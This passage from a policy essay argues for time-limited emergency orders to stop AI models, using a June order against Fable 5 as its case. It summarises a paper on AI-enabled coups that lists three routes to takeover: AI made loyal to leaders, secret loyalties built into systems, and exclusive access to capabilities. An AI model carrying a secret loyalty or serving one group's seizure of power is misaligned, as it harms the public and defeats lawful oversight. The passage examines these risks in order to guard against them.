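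*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the opposing fear. Anyone seizing power has until now needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. AI systems may be able to replace them, much as the refund agent replaces staff who might have objected to the chief executive's order. The paper describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that others rely on, or a few people could have access to advanced AI capabilities that nobody else has.

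The power to stop models is less dangerous than control over their training or instructions, because it doesn't let anyone give them orders. But an official who can choose whose models to stop can create the last of those three situations by shutting down everyone else's. From June 26 to June 30, selected American companies and government agencies could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. Nothing suggests that anybody abused those four days. Mythos 5 had been restricted to partners before the order too, and giving defenders early access to a strong cybersecurity tool is a sensible policy. But an official who wanted to keep an advantage could give the same reason, and without a published assessment, outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

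Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing advanced abilities among several independent groups. Sharing makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also means more people could misuse a dangerous model or have it stolen. Fewer holders may be safer when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a single holder may be the greater danger when a model could run a government department. Emergency rules therefore have to allow a quick stop without leaving the choice of models to one person for long.

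One possible check is an emergency order that expires. A named official could stop a model for 72 hours on the evidence available if he gave his reasons in writing to the company, a court and a committee of the legislature. The stop would then end unless a panel that he can't appoint or dismiss had seen the technical evidence and confirmed the order. The same test would have to apply to every model with the same ability. Under these rules, the June order would have lapsed on June 15 unless the panel had explained why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the eight other models that could do the same thing.

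Seventy-two hours may be too short to understand a complicated fault. Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to review the evidence and finish the new filter. The panel could extend a stop for that reason, but it should have to vote again each time, or an emergency order would turn into a permanent ban. An official could also issue a new order with slightly different wording every three days, so the law would have to count repeated orders as one if they rest on the same grounds.

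The panel would also need to be checked. If it published its votes and reasons, without the dangerous technical details, courts, journalists and rival experts could examine them. Random reviews of its old decisions could show whether it tends to favour the government or the companies. A US panel would also have no power abroad, so whatever it decided about Fable 5, people could still use Kimi K2.7 to produce the demonstration that started the dispute.
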